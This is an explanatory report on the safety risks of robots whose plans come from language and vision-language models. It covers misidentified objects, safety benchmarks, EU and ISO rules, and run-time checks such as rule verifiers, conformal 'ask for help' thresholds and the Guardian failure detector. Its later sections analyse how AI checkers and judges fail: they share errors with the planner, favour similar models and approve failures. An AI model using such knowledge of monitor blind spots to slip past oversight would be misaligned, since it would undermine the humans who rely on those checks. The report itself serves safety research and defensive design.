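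Conventional safeguards reduce some of the harm from a wrong label. A limit on the arm's force protects a hand that the robot has mistaken for a sponge, because the limit doesn't depend on the label. But it can't protect anyone from the hazardous contents of a misidentified bottle, because the robot can handle the bottle without exceeding the limit.

### The 2023 death at a South Korean packing plant

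In a widely reported death in November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a worker and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one. The death looked at first like a recognition error. The first account, a Yonhap news agency story published in The Korea Times as *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), said the robot had apparently failed to tell him from the boxes of produce it was handling.

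Police gave a different account a day later. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station said the machine had no advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another police official said the man had approached the robot carrying a box, which probably triggered it. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the official said. The Associated Press story in Quartz, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine, although police were still looking for defects.

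None of these reports mentions a language model, and the police description makes it very unlikely that one was involved. If the official was right about the trigger, the sensors detected a real box, and the machine responded to it regardless of who was holding it. Responding to any box within reach was presumably safe as long as boxes arrived on their own. This partly resembles a learned shortcut, but the machine was simple and had a fixed job.

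No well-documented injury seems to involve a language-model planner that misidentified an object. This is only mildly reassuring, because few robots with such planners work in homes so far, and a hospital that treats someone for swallowing cleaner has little reason to record which model chose the bottle.

### Plans that work and plans that are safe

There is no accident data, so the evidence on danger comes from tests of planners. SayCan scores a step only by its usefulness and its chance of success, and neither falls when the step is dangerous. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) notes that a relevant and feasible action on a tabletop may still be unsafe, because the surroundings can make an ordinary task hazardous.

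*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties separately with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot can place the knife on the table, or it can open a drawer, put the knife in and close the drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach.

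The planner receives each task in a formal planning language, as a list of objects, facts and permitted actions. The facts include whatever makes an action dangerous, such as a child near the table, but the planner isn't told which actions are dangerous. A program then works through the plan and keeps a counter $d$, which starts at zero. If action $a_i$ has a danger condition $c$ and an amount of danger $\delta$, then

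$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta & \text{if } c \text{ holds just before } a_i, \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Putting the knife on the table raises the counter only if the child is near the table. A plan counts as safe if it reaches the goal and the counter is still zero at the end. The same plan always gets the same verdict because the check doesn't use a language model.

The researchers also calculated a score called safety intention to find out whether models that plan badly at least try to avoid danger. The program fills in whatever a plan's next action requires, so that even a broken plan runs to the end, and then checks the counter. The table gives percentages for 1,044 difficult tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how often the model wrote a plan that would work and do harm.

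| Model | Plan reaches the goal | Plan avoids danger (safety intention) | Plan works but is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.4 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 71.6 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 99.3 | 56.7 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5 | 52.0 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.3 |

The small Llama model is nearly harmless because hardly any of its plans work. The larger one avoids danger slightly more often, but it produces far more plans that a robot could carry out, including dangerous ones. Across 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of plans that reached the goal by 26.8 percentage points and safety intention by only 4.5. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of safe plans is close to the product of the two scores, so larger models complete more tasks safely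 mainly because they complete more tasks.

High safety intention appeared only in three commercial models that reason before answering. Reasoning alone didn't produce it, since DeepSeek's reasoning version planned almost perfectly but avoided danger no better than some models without reasoning. Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks lowered GPT-5 mini's rate of safe plans by 22.9 percentage points, though the model still planned almost perfectly.

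These rates come from 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult, so they are not estimates for an ordinary kitchen. Even on a sample of the easier tasks, two large models outside the panel completed only 60% and 64% safely. A language model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that had passed automatic checks. The researchers ran the models in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

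DESPITE gives the planner the right name for every object, so it doesn't measure the effect of recognition errors. Suppose a VLM reports the knife as a spatula 5% of the time, and the planner always leaves spatulas on the table. A planner that avoids danger 81.4% of the time with correct names would then avoid it about 77% of the time. A better planner that avoids danger 99% of the time with correct names would drop to about 94%, and wrong names would cause about five of the six percentage points of failures.

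### Refusing a bad command and carrying out a good one

A planner may recognise an obviously harmful request and still carry out an innocent one dangerously. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests how planners handle both kinds of request, using a framework called SAFEL and 942 scenarios called EMBODYGUARD. More than half of the scenarios contain a malicious command, which the planner should refuse. The others contain an ordinary command with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper. The planner should accept these commands but deal with the hazard first, in this case by removing the wrapper.

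Twelve of the 13 models refused between 83% and 99% of the malicious commands, and all 13 accepted every ordinary one. They did much worse at planning the ordinary tasks safely. OpenAI's o1 did best, succeeding in 44.75% of them, while GPT-4o succeeded in 41.75%. Four models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, never succeeded.

The o1 model failed in 55.25% of the scenarios. Its plans were missing a step in 34% of scenarios, used an undefined action or object in 12.25%, missed the goal in 4.75% and used an object in an unsuitable way in 4.25%. It never put steps in the wrong order. The total overstates the danger, because a robot that receives an undefined action would most likely stop. Some of the missing steps may also be harmless, since the checking program looks for any earlier action that a later one needs.

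In *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the planner controls a simulated one-armed household robot and has to search for objects it hasn't seen yet. The benchmark has five tasks for each of five hazards, which are fire, water, injury, damaged objects and contaminated food. Each task has safety rules, such as closing a tap within three steps or cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it. A run succeeds only if the robot finishes the task and breaks no rule.

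When the instruction contained only the task, o4-mini succeeded in 1.33% of runs (one in 75) and GPT-5 mini in none. When the instruction also stated the rules, o4-mini succeeded in 28% and GPT-5 mini in 24%. Comparing the two conditions helps separate not knowing a rule from being unable to follow it. Stating the rules helped a lot, but nearly three quarters of the runs still failed.

The test without stated rules is harsher than it looks, because a sensible person would know to turn off the tap but could not guess that the limit was three steps. Some of the difficulty is also unrelated to safety. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 mini go straight to objects it had not yet seen, its success with stated rules rose from 24% to 36%, and it reached 45% when they also let the model use objects while its only hand was full.

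### Which of these failures come from associations

None of these studies varied a cue while holding the evidence fixed, so any account of the causes is partly guesswork. The table gives the most plausible source of each type of failure and a test that could confirm it. The fire example comes from a test, described below, of directions rather than handling.

| Failure | Plausible source | A test that would help |
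|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves a knife on a table near a child | "Put down" goes with "table", or the planner overlooks the child | Put the child beside the drawer, so that the table is the safe place |
| The robot toasts a sandwich in its wrapper | The usual routine has no unwrapping step, or the planner skips one it knows | Ask the model to list the hazards before it plans |
| The robot pours cleaning solution on a rag to wipe a TV, and the rag may drip | Missing knowledge about liquids and screens | Ask directly which way of wetting the rag is safer |
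| The robot adds salt without checking how salty the food is | Missing step | Add the check to the request |
| The robot turns off a tap too late | Unstated rule or bad sequencing | State the limit |
| The planner sends people to an office during a fire | The word "important" outweighs the exit | Replace the important papers with worthless ones |

The knife error is the most likely to come from a spurious association, because the planner has the decisive fact and almost certainly knows that knives are dangerous to children. "Put down" and "table" often appear together in ordinary text, as "drink" and "fridge" do. A planner that always chose the drawer would pass the original task but fail the crossed version, where the child is beside the drawer.

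Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) report the evacuation failure in *Before We Trust Them*, first circulated in January 2026 as *Safety Not Found (404)*. They told language models that a building was on fire and had them choose one of four directions. In the simple version, all five models chose the exit every time. The harder version adds that important thesis materials are elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in 67 of 100 trials, the professor's office in 32, and a server room, which the story never mentioned, in one. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 still chose the exit every time.

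Gemini 2.5 Flash got the simple version right every time, so its errors didn't come from missing the knowledge that people should leave a burning building. The mention of the materials apparently outweighed that knowledge, which is consistent with a misleading cue. All 100 trials used the same prompt, though, so the 67% measures how much the model's answers varied on one story, not how often it would fail in fires generally.

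The same study shows how an average can hide a bias. Han and colleagues showed models five frames from a video of a route and asked which way the camera turned. Most models were correct in 40% to 60% of cases, and they often answered "right" regardless of the route. A model that always answered "right" would score 50% on a balanced set but get every left turn wrong. The researchers suggest that models may favor "right" because it also means "correct", but they did not test this. A robot with this bias would turn the wrong way at every left turn, while its average score would make it look merely unreliable.

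Missing steps and missed time limits look more like ordinary planning failures. An association may still contribute when the usual routine omits a step that the scene requires. Zhang and colleagues found that tasks were harder to do safely when the safe plan needed more actions than the dangerous one, as one would expect if models default to the short, familiar plan. But a model without that habit could also lose track of an extra step.

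### What the rules require in December 2026

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for factory robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second part covers the installations that companies build around robots. ISO (2025) published the current first part on 5 February 2025, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the update as the first major revision since 2011. The standard excludes household consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can use, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a home kitchen.

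Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists changes in the 2025 version, including rules on cybersecurity and new classes of robot, each with functional safety requirements and test methods. Functional safety means that a protective function, such as an emergency stop, works when someone needs it. A robot could meet these requirements and still pick up the wrong chemical. A company that installs a robot to handle chemicals would presumably consider a mix-up in its risk assessment, but that depends on someone thinking of the possibility.

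In the EU, two laws overlap, and their dates have moved. The machinery regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed those duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
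|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The machinery regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and by the same date new AI requirements within the machinery regulation |

Under the amendment, the high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028, so as of December 2026, a manufacturer of a robot with a language-model planner does not yet have to meet either version. Lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers overlapping rules and required the new ones to give a consistent level of protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change removes AI safety components in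 machines from strict requirements designed for AI. Whether the change weakens protection depends mostly on what the Commission writes, as EUROGIP also points out.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of misrecognised objects. The amending law lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness or accuracy among the risks that the duties for high-risk AI address, and a planner that relies on a spurious association can have all of these problems. But the planned machinery requirements cover only AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety are an anti-collision device, a vision system that detects people and a control system for a safety component. The duties would clearly cover a vision system that overlooks a person, but a language model that chooses between two bottles has no obvious safety function.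 Its manufacturer could argue that it is not a safety component, even though the choice can poison someone.

A home robot might fall outside the machinery regulation. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, and people could well dispute whether a robot that fetches bottles counts as such an appliance.

A manufacturer may replace the language model in a robot it has already sold, and the new model may confuse objects that the old one did not. The regulation recognises that digital changes can be "substantial modifications", but a change the manufacturer had not planned counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires new guards or protective devices, or measures for stability or mechanical strength. A guard cannot stop a robot from choosing the wrong bottle, so on a plain reading,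 a new model that causes the robot to serve glass cleaner would not count.

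## Checks between the plan and the movement

A check that compares a planner's choice with the request, the scene or a rule before the gripper closes can still stop the robot from picking up the wrong bottle. Better training data makes such errors rarer, but a run-time check works with whatever planner the robot already has. Self-correction prompts, rewritten requests and matching a movement to the written step, all covered earlier, can each leave a wrong label in place.

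### Checking the plan against rules

A program that compares the plan with the scene list catches invented objects, but it misses a wrong plan that names only real ones. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a fuller check, in which the program works through the plan on a copy of its record of the world. For each step, it tests whether the preconditions hold, applies the effects, and infers whether anything is now in an unsafe state. If a step fails a check, the program returns the reason.

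Suppose a builder declares that a cleaning product in a fridge is an unsafe state. A plan to put the glass cleaner in the fridge then fails at its last step, so the rule corrects a planner that associates blue liquids with fridges. But if the recognition model has labelled the cleaner "sports drink", the plan is to put a sports drink in the fridge, which breaks no rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a plan can pass verification while relying on outdated perception or incomplete conditions.

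*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes ViLaIn-TAMP, a system that combines rules with a geometric check for a two-armed cooking robot. A small VLM finds and names the objects. GPT-4o then describes the starting state from the picture and writes the goal from the instruction. A conventional planner searches for steps that lead from the starting state to the goal, and a motion planner looks for collision-free paths. If either search fails, GPT-4o receives the reason, for instance that the arm fetching the knife would hit the other arm, and revises its description up to three times.

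On five simulated cooking tasks, ViLaIn-TAMP succeeded 17.5 percentage points more often on average than a system in which a model wrote the steps directly. Much of its success came from the revisions, since without them it completed only 45% of trials. The comparison system often produced a valid plan for the wrong task, such as moving food to the plate instead of the cutting board, an error ViLaIn-TAMP never made.

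The system sometimes failed because the VLM had misnamed an object, such as an apple detected as a tomato. The goal comes from the words of the instruction, so a request for the apple should produce a goal about an apple that is not among the detected objects. The search then finds no plan, and the robot fails without touching anything. If an apple and a tomato were both on the table with their names swapped, the same checks would approve a plan that slices the tomato instead of the apple. If GPT-4o is told during the revision step that there is no apple, it might rewrite the goal around the tomato. That would save the task if the "tomato" is the apple, but otherwise the robot would act on the wrong object.

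### Asking a person when unsure

A planner can also measure its own uncertainty and ask for help when its confidence is low. Choosing the threshold for asking is difficult because a language model's stated probabilities are often too high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from examples with known answers.

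Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. Beforehand, the builder collects $N$ example requests, marks the correct step in each, and computes a score for each example:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - (\text{probability the model gave to the correct step}).$$

To keep the correct step among the robot's options in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new requests, the builder sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, called $\hat q$. The robot keeps every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks a person.

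In a made-up set of nine examples, the model gave the correct steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. The target is 80%, so $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the cutoff is the score at position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. That score is 0.55, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.45.

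Now someone asks the robot to put the cleaning fluid away, and the cleaner is the bottle on the left.

| Situation | Probability of "left bottle to cupboard" | Probability of "right bottle to cupboard" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels are hard to read | 0.50 | 0.46 | Keeps both options and asks |
| The recognition model names both bottles correctly | 0.93 | 0.05 | Puts the cleaner away |
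| The recognition model swaps the names | 0.05 | 0.93 | Puts the drink away without asking |

With a target of 90%, the position would be 9 and the threshold 0.20, so the robot would ask more often, but the robot in the last row still would not ask.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model's probabilities are, provided that new requests resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues saw this when they tried GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E over A and B regardless of content. The robot compensated by asking more questions. In a kitchen test, it needed help in 86% of trials with GPT-3.5 and 67% with Google's PaLM 2, and the plan was right in 87% of trials with either model.

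Calibration can account for a spurious association that appears in the calibration examples. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover the swapped bottles, though, because it assumes that the text given to the planner describes the objects correctly. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so with a target of 95%, a robot could get every two-bottle request wrong and still meet the target if such requests made up less than 5% of the total. To get the guarantee for these requests, a builder would have to calibrate on them separately. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 examples of single-step tasks.

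Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain its options before the threshold applies, and warns that the method suffers when the model reasons poorly. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) studied such a case, in which a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma was confidently wrong about what to do in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. To keep the right action in the set, the threshold had to be so low that all six actions passed, and the robot asked for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalised other actions above the threshold cut it to 9.7%. In both cases the robot completed 98.7% of missions correctly with help. The guarantee also held in 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, such as cars and fire hydrants, but the text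 again supplied the objects' correct names.

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, apply conformal prediction to the object's name as well as the plan. Their software takes the second-highest score among the possible names and calculates the share of example pictures in which the correct name scored above it. If the share is too low, the robot looks again. In driving tests with a small robot and a simulator, the full method, which also included further training, reduced the variability of the model's output by up to 40% and raised the probability of meeting the task's rules by up to 5%.

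The check catches cases where the top scores are close, but not confident errors. A glass cleaner beside drinking glasses might score 88% for "sports drink" and 12% for "glass cleaner". The software would accept "sports drink" if the correct name scored above 12% in nearly all the example pictures. Including pictures of cleaners beside drinking glasses would lower that share, so the builder again has to anticipate the cue.

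The approach is still spreading. *CPNav* (2026) calibrates a VLM's scores for navigation actions, and *MIGU* (2026) combines a VLM's guess about the intended object with the direction the person is pointing. Asking a yes-or-no question when the intended object was still unclear raised *MIGU*'s planning success from 83.3% to 91.7%. Pointing is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned about objects. However, the paper lists as limitations that the method assumes the VLM's associations don't badly distort the pointing evidence, and that the VLM's confidence is not calibrated.

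### Models trained to spot failures

A second model can check a plan and its execution, instead of measuring the planner's uncertainty. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, to do this at two points. Before the robot moves, Guardian uses the instruction and a picture of the scene to judge whether the plan is correct. After each step, it uses the step's description and pictures from before and after to judge whether the step succeeded.

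Failed attempts are scarce in robot recordings, so the researchers made over 36,000 training examples, about half of them failures, by altering successful ones. In a simulator, they changed the movement, for example by leaving the gripper open. With real recordings, they mostly changed the text, so that a video of a robot moving a spoon might come with an instruction to move a fork. The table shows the percentage of each kind of case that Guardian judged correctly.

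| Plan before the movement | Judged correctly | Step after the movement | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 92 | Successful step | 91 |
| Contradictory steps | 100 | No progress | 96 |
| Wrong place or state | 90 | Missed grasp or push | 89 |
| Wrong order | 88 | Gripper not closed | 86 |
| Missing step | 86 | Wrong object | 85 |
| **Wrong object** | **63** | Wrong place or state | 61 |

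Guardian caught 85% of wrong-object errors in completed steps but only 63% in plans. This is probably because the pictures from before and after a step show which object moved, while a plan contains only a name that Guardian has to match to something in the scene. The check therefore works better after the robot has already handled the wrong object, which is too late for mistakes that can't be undone. For example, a robot can take a bottle of cleaner back out of the fridge, but only if nobody has drunk from it first.

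Even the 63% figure may be optimistic for errors caused by associations. The researchers created wrong-object plans by having a language model replace one object with another. A planner misled by an association makes errors that look plausible, and a second VLM may reject those less often than arbitrary swaps.

If 50 of 1,000 plans named the wrong object and the other 950 were valid, then at the rates in the table Guardian would catch about 32 of the 50 and also reject 76 valid plans, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. That is tolerable if the robot replans after an alarm, but a person who had to answer each one might soon stop paying attention.

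When Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian to an existing robot system, average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%. In tests on a real arm, people sometimes moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one during the task. Under these disturbances, Guardian raised success at putting food in a box from 4 of 20 trials to 15. The same VLM without the failure training also helped under disturbance, but it lowered success on the undisturbed task from 15 of 20 trials to 12.

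A person also read 300 of Guardian's written explanations. Between 68% and 93% of its mistakes, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the picture rather than faulty reasoning about it. A checker of this kind therefore tends to fail by misidentifying what is in the picture, which is also how the robot mistook the cleaner for the drink.

Other monitors respond only to change. *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) tracks every object more than 20 times a second and calls the planner again when an object appears or disappears, or when the user changes the goal. If someone removes the cleaner while the arm is on its way, the monitor detects it immediately, but it raises no alarm if the system has labeled the cleaner a drink from the start, because nothing changes. The system measures each object's position with a depth camera and a stored 3D model, but it selects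 the 3D model by the object's label.

### Predicting collisions

A safety layer can also inform the planner before it commits to a step. *Safe Planner* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network, trained on simulated attempts, to predict how many collisions each of the robot's skills would cause with a given object. The network receives a picture of the scene and pictures of the object from five sides. Software turns the predictions into a ranking in plain words, such as "The safest operator is to pick the bowl", and adds it to the prompt of the planner, GPT-4V.

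The layer made the robot clear a path first. When the target was a box under a tomato can, the planner moved the can before the box. Without the layer, it pulled the box out directly. The table compares the planner with and without the layer. Collisions on the real arm are scored as 1 for a displaced object and 2 for an overturned one.

| Test | Collisions with the layer | Collisions without | Success with the layer | Success without |
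|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, chair, at least 5 objects | 6.21 | 10.59 | 82% | 83% |
| Simulated, table, at least 5 objects | 4.33 | 5.42 | 73% | 80% |
| Real arm, 3 objects | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Real arm, 7 objects | 1.0 | 2.1 | 70% | 0% |

In the simulator, the extra steps gave the robot more chances to fail, so its success rate fell slightly. On the crowded real table, the arm could not reach the target without clearing the way. Each real-arm figure comes from only ten runs.

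Li and colleagues define safety as the number of collisions and leave other kinds, such as limits on force, to future work. Their layer would give the same advice about two bottles of the same shape with different contents. The advantage of predicting from pictures of an object's shape and surroundings is that a wrong name for the object need not affect the predictions.

### When planner and checker make the same mistake

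The main objection to checking one model with another is that both may have learned the same association. If the planner mistakes the blue bottle beside the glasses for a drink, a second VLM with similar training data may well make the same mistake. *VReAct* (2026) argues that a judge built on the same model as the planner is least reliable where the planner is, so its agreement is weak evidence that the plan is right. In *As Expected?* (2026), one model chose the actions and also checked whether the results matched its expectations. Its checks matched human labels in 87% of easy cases but only 65% of hard ones, which involved changes to objects or their arrangement.

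Using a different model to check the plan helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

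These studies used text questions, not objects on a counter, so the size of the overlap between a robot's planner and its checker could be quite different. But a measure that Goel and colleagues build on makes the consequences easy to calculate. If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and err independently, they are both right or both wrong in a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

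of cases. If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The coefficient $k$ is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always fail together. When both models have the same error rate $e$, they are both wrong in a share $e^2 + k\,e(1-e)$ of cases. Suppose the planner and the checker each pick the wrong one of two bottles in 5% of requests, and the robot acts only when they agree. Because there are only two bottles, the models agree whenever both are wrong, so the robot acts on the wrong choice.

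| Error consistency $k$ | Wrong deliveries per 1,000 requests | Planner's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50 | – |
| 0 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 38 | 24% |
| 1 | 50 | 0% |

An independent checker would make wrong deliveries 20 times rarer. At a consistency of 0.5, it doesn't quite halve them.

A single shared cue can produce a high $k$. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests come from ordinary scenes, where each model is wrong 1% of the time, and 50 come from scenes with the cleaner beside the glasses, where each is wrong 80% of the time. Suppose also that the models err independently within each kind of scene. Each model's overall error rate is then 4.95%, about the same as before. The expected number of requests on which both are wrong is about 0.1 in the ordinary scenes and $50 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 32$ in the misleading ones. The total is about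 32 wrong deliveries, compared with the 2.5 expected if the models erred independently at their overall rates, and $k$ is 0.63.

Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

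VLMs also tend to approve behavior they should reject. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) tested more than 13 families of models on judging recordings of agents on websites, desktop computers and a simulated robot. Some models detected as few as half of the failures. The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent used different models, and it also affected majority voting.

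Their remedy has the judge first describe what success should look like, using only the task and, for instance, the opening picture, and then examine what the agent did. This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points. In the kitchen, a checker would write that the bottle should have a label naming a cleaning product before it saw which bottle the planner had chosen. That could stop the checker from just accepting the planner's choice, but it would not help if the checker itself then mistook the cleaner for a drink.

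A second model can still be useful despite this objection. Guardian raised success and caught some wrong objects. But the objection does mean that a builder can't estimate how often both models fail by multiplying their error rates. The builder has to run the planner and checker on the same crossed tests and count the joint failures.

### Evidence from outside the model

Independence requires evidence that the shared association can't distort. Which signal provides it depends on the two objects that the robot might confuse.

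| Signal | A mistake it could expose | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | A mug labelled as a bottle | A drink and a cleaner in bottles of the same shape |
| Weight | A full cup labelled as a dry sponge | Bottles that hold similar amounts of liquid |
| Touch | A soft fruit labelled as a glass ornament | Anything about the contents of a rigid bottle |
| Barcode | Cleaner labelled as a drink | A drink bottle that someone has refilled with cleaner |
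| Person | The wrong bottle, if the person can see it | The wrong bottle, if the question only repeats the wrong name |

For the two blue bottles, depth, weight and touch add almost nothing, and the barcode is the strongest of the automatic checks. Suppose a scanner wrongly confirms the planner's choice in 1% of cases, independently of the planner's errors. Of the 50 wrong choices per 1,000 requests, about 0.5 would get through, compared with 32 for the second VLM with the shared cue. The scanner's result has to go to an ordinary program that looks up the product, because if it goes into the VLM's prompt, the model may still give more weight to the colour and the glasses.

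A person can also provide an independent check, but only if the robot's question does not repeat the planner's error. Someone in the next room will probably say yes to "Shall I pour the sports drink?" whichever bottle the robot is holding. A photograph of the bottle with its label showing gives the person a chance to notice that it is the wrong one.

Scanning or asking every time would be slow, so a builder will want to do it only when a mistake could be dangerous. Requiring a scan before the robot pours from any container, whatever its label, or hands one to somebody who has asked for a drink is safer than checking only objects labelled as hazardous. Checking by label fails in the worst case, when the robot has labelled the cleaner as a drink.
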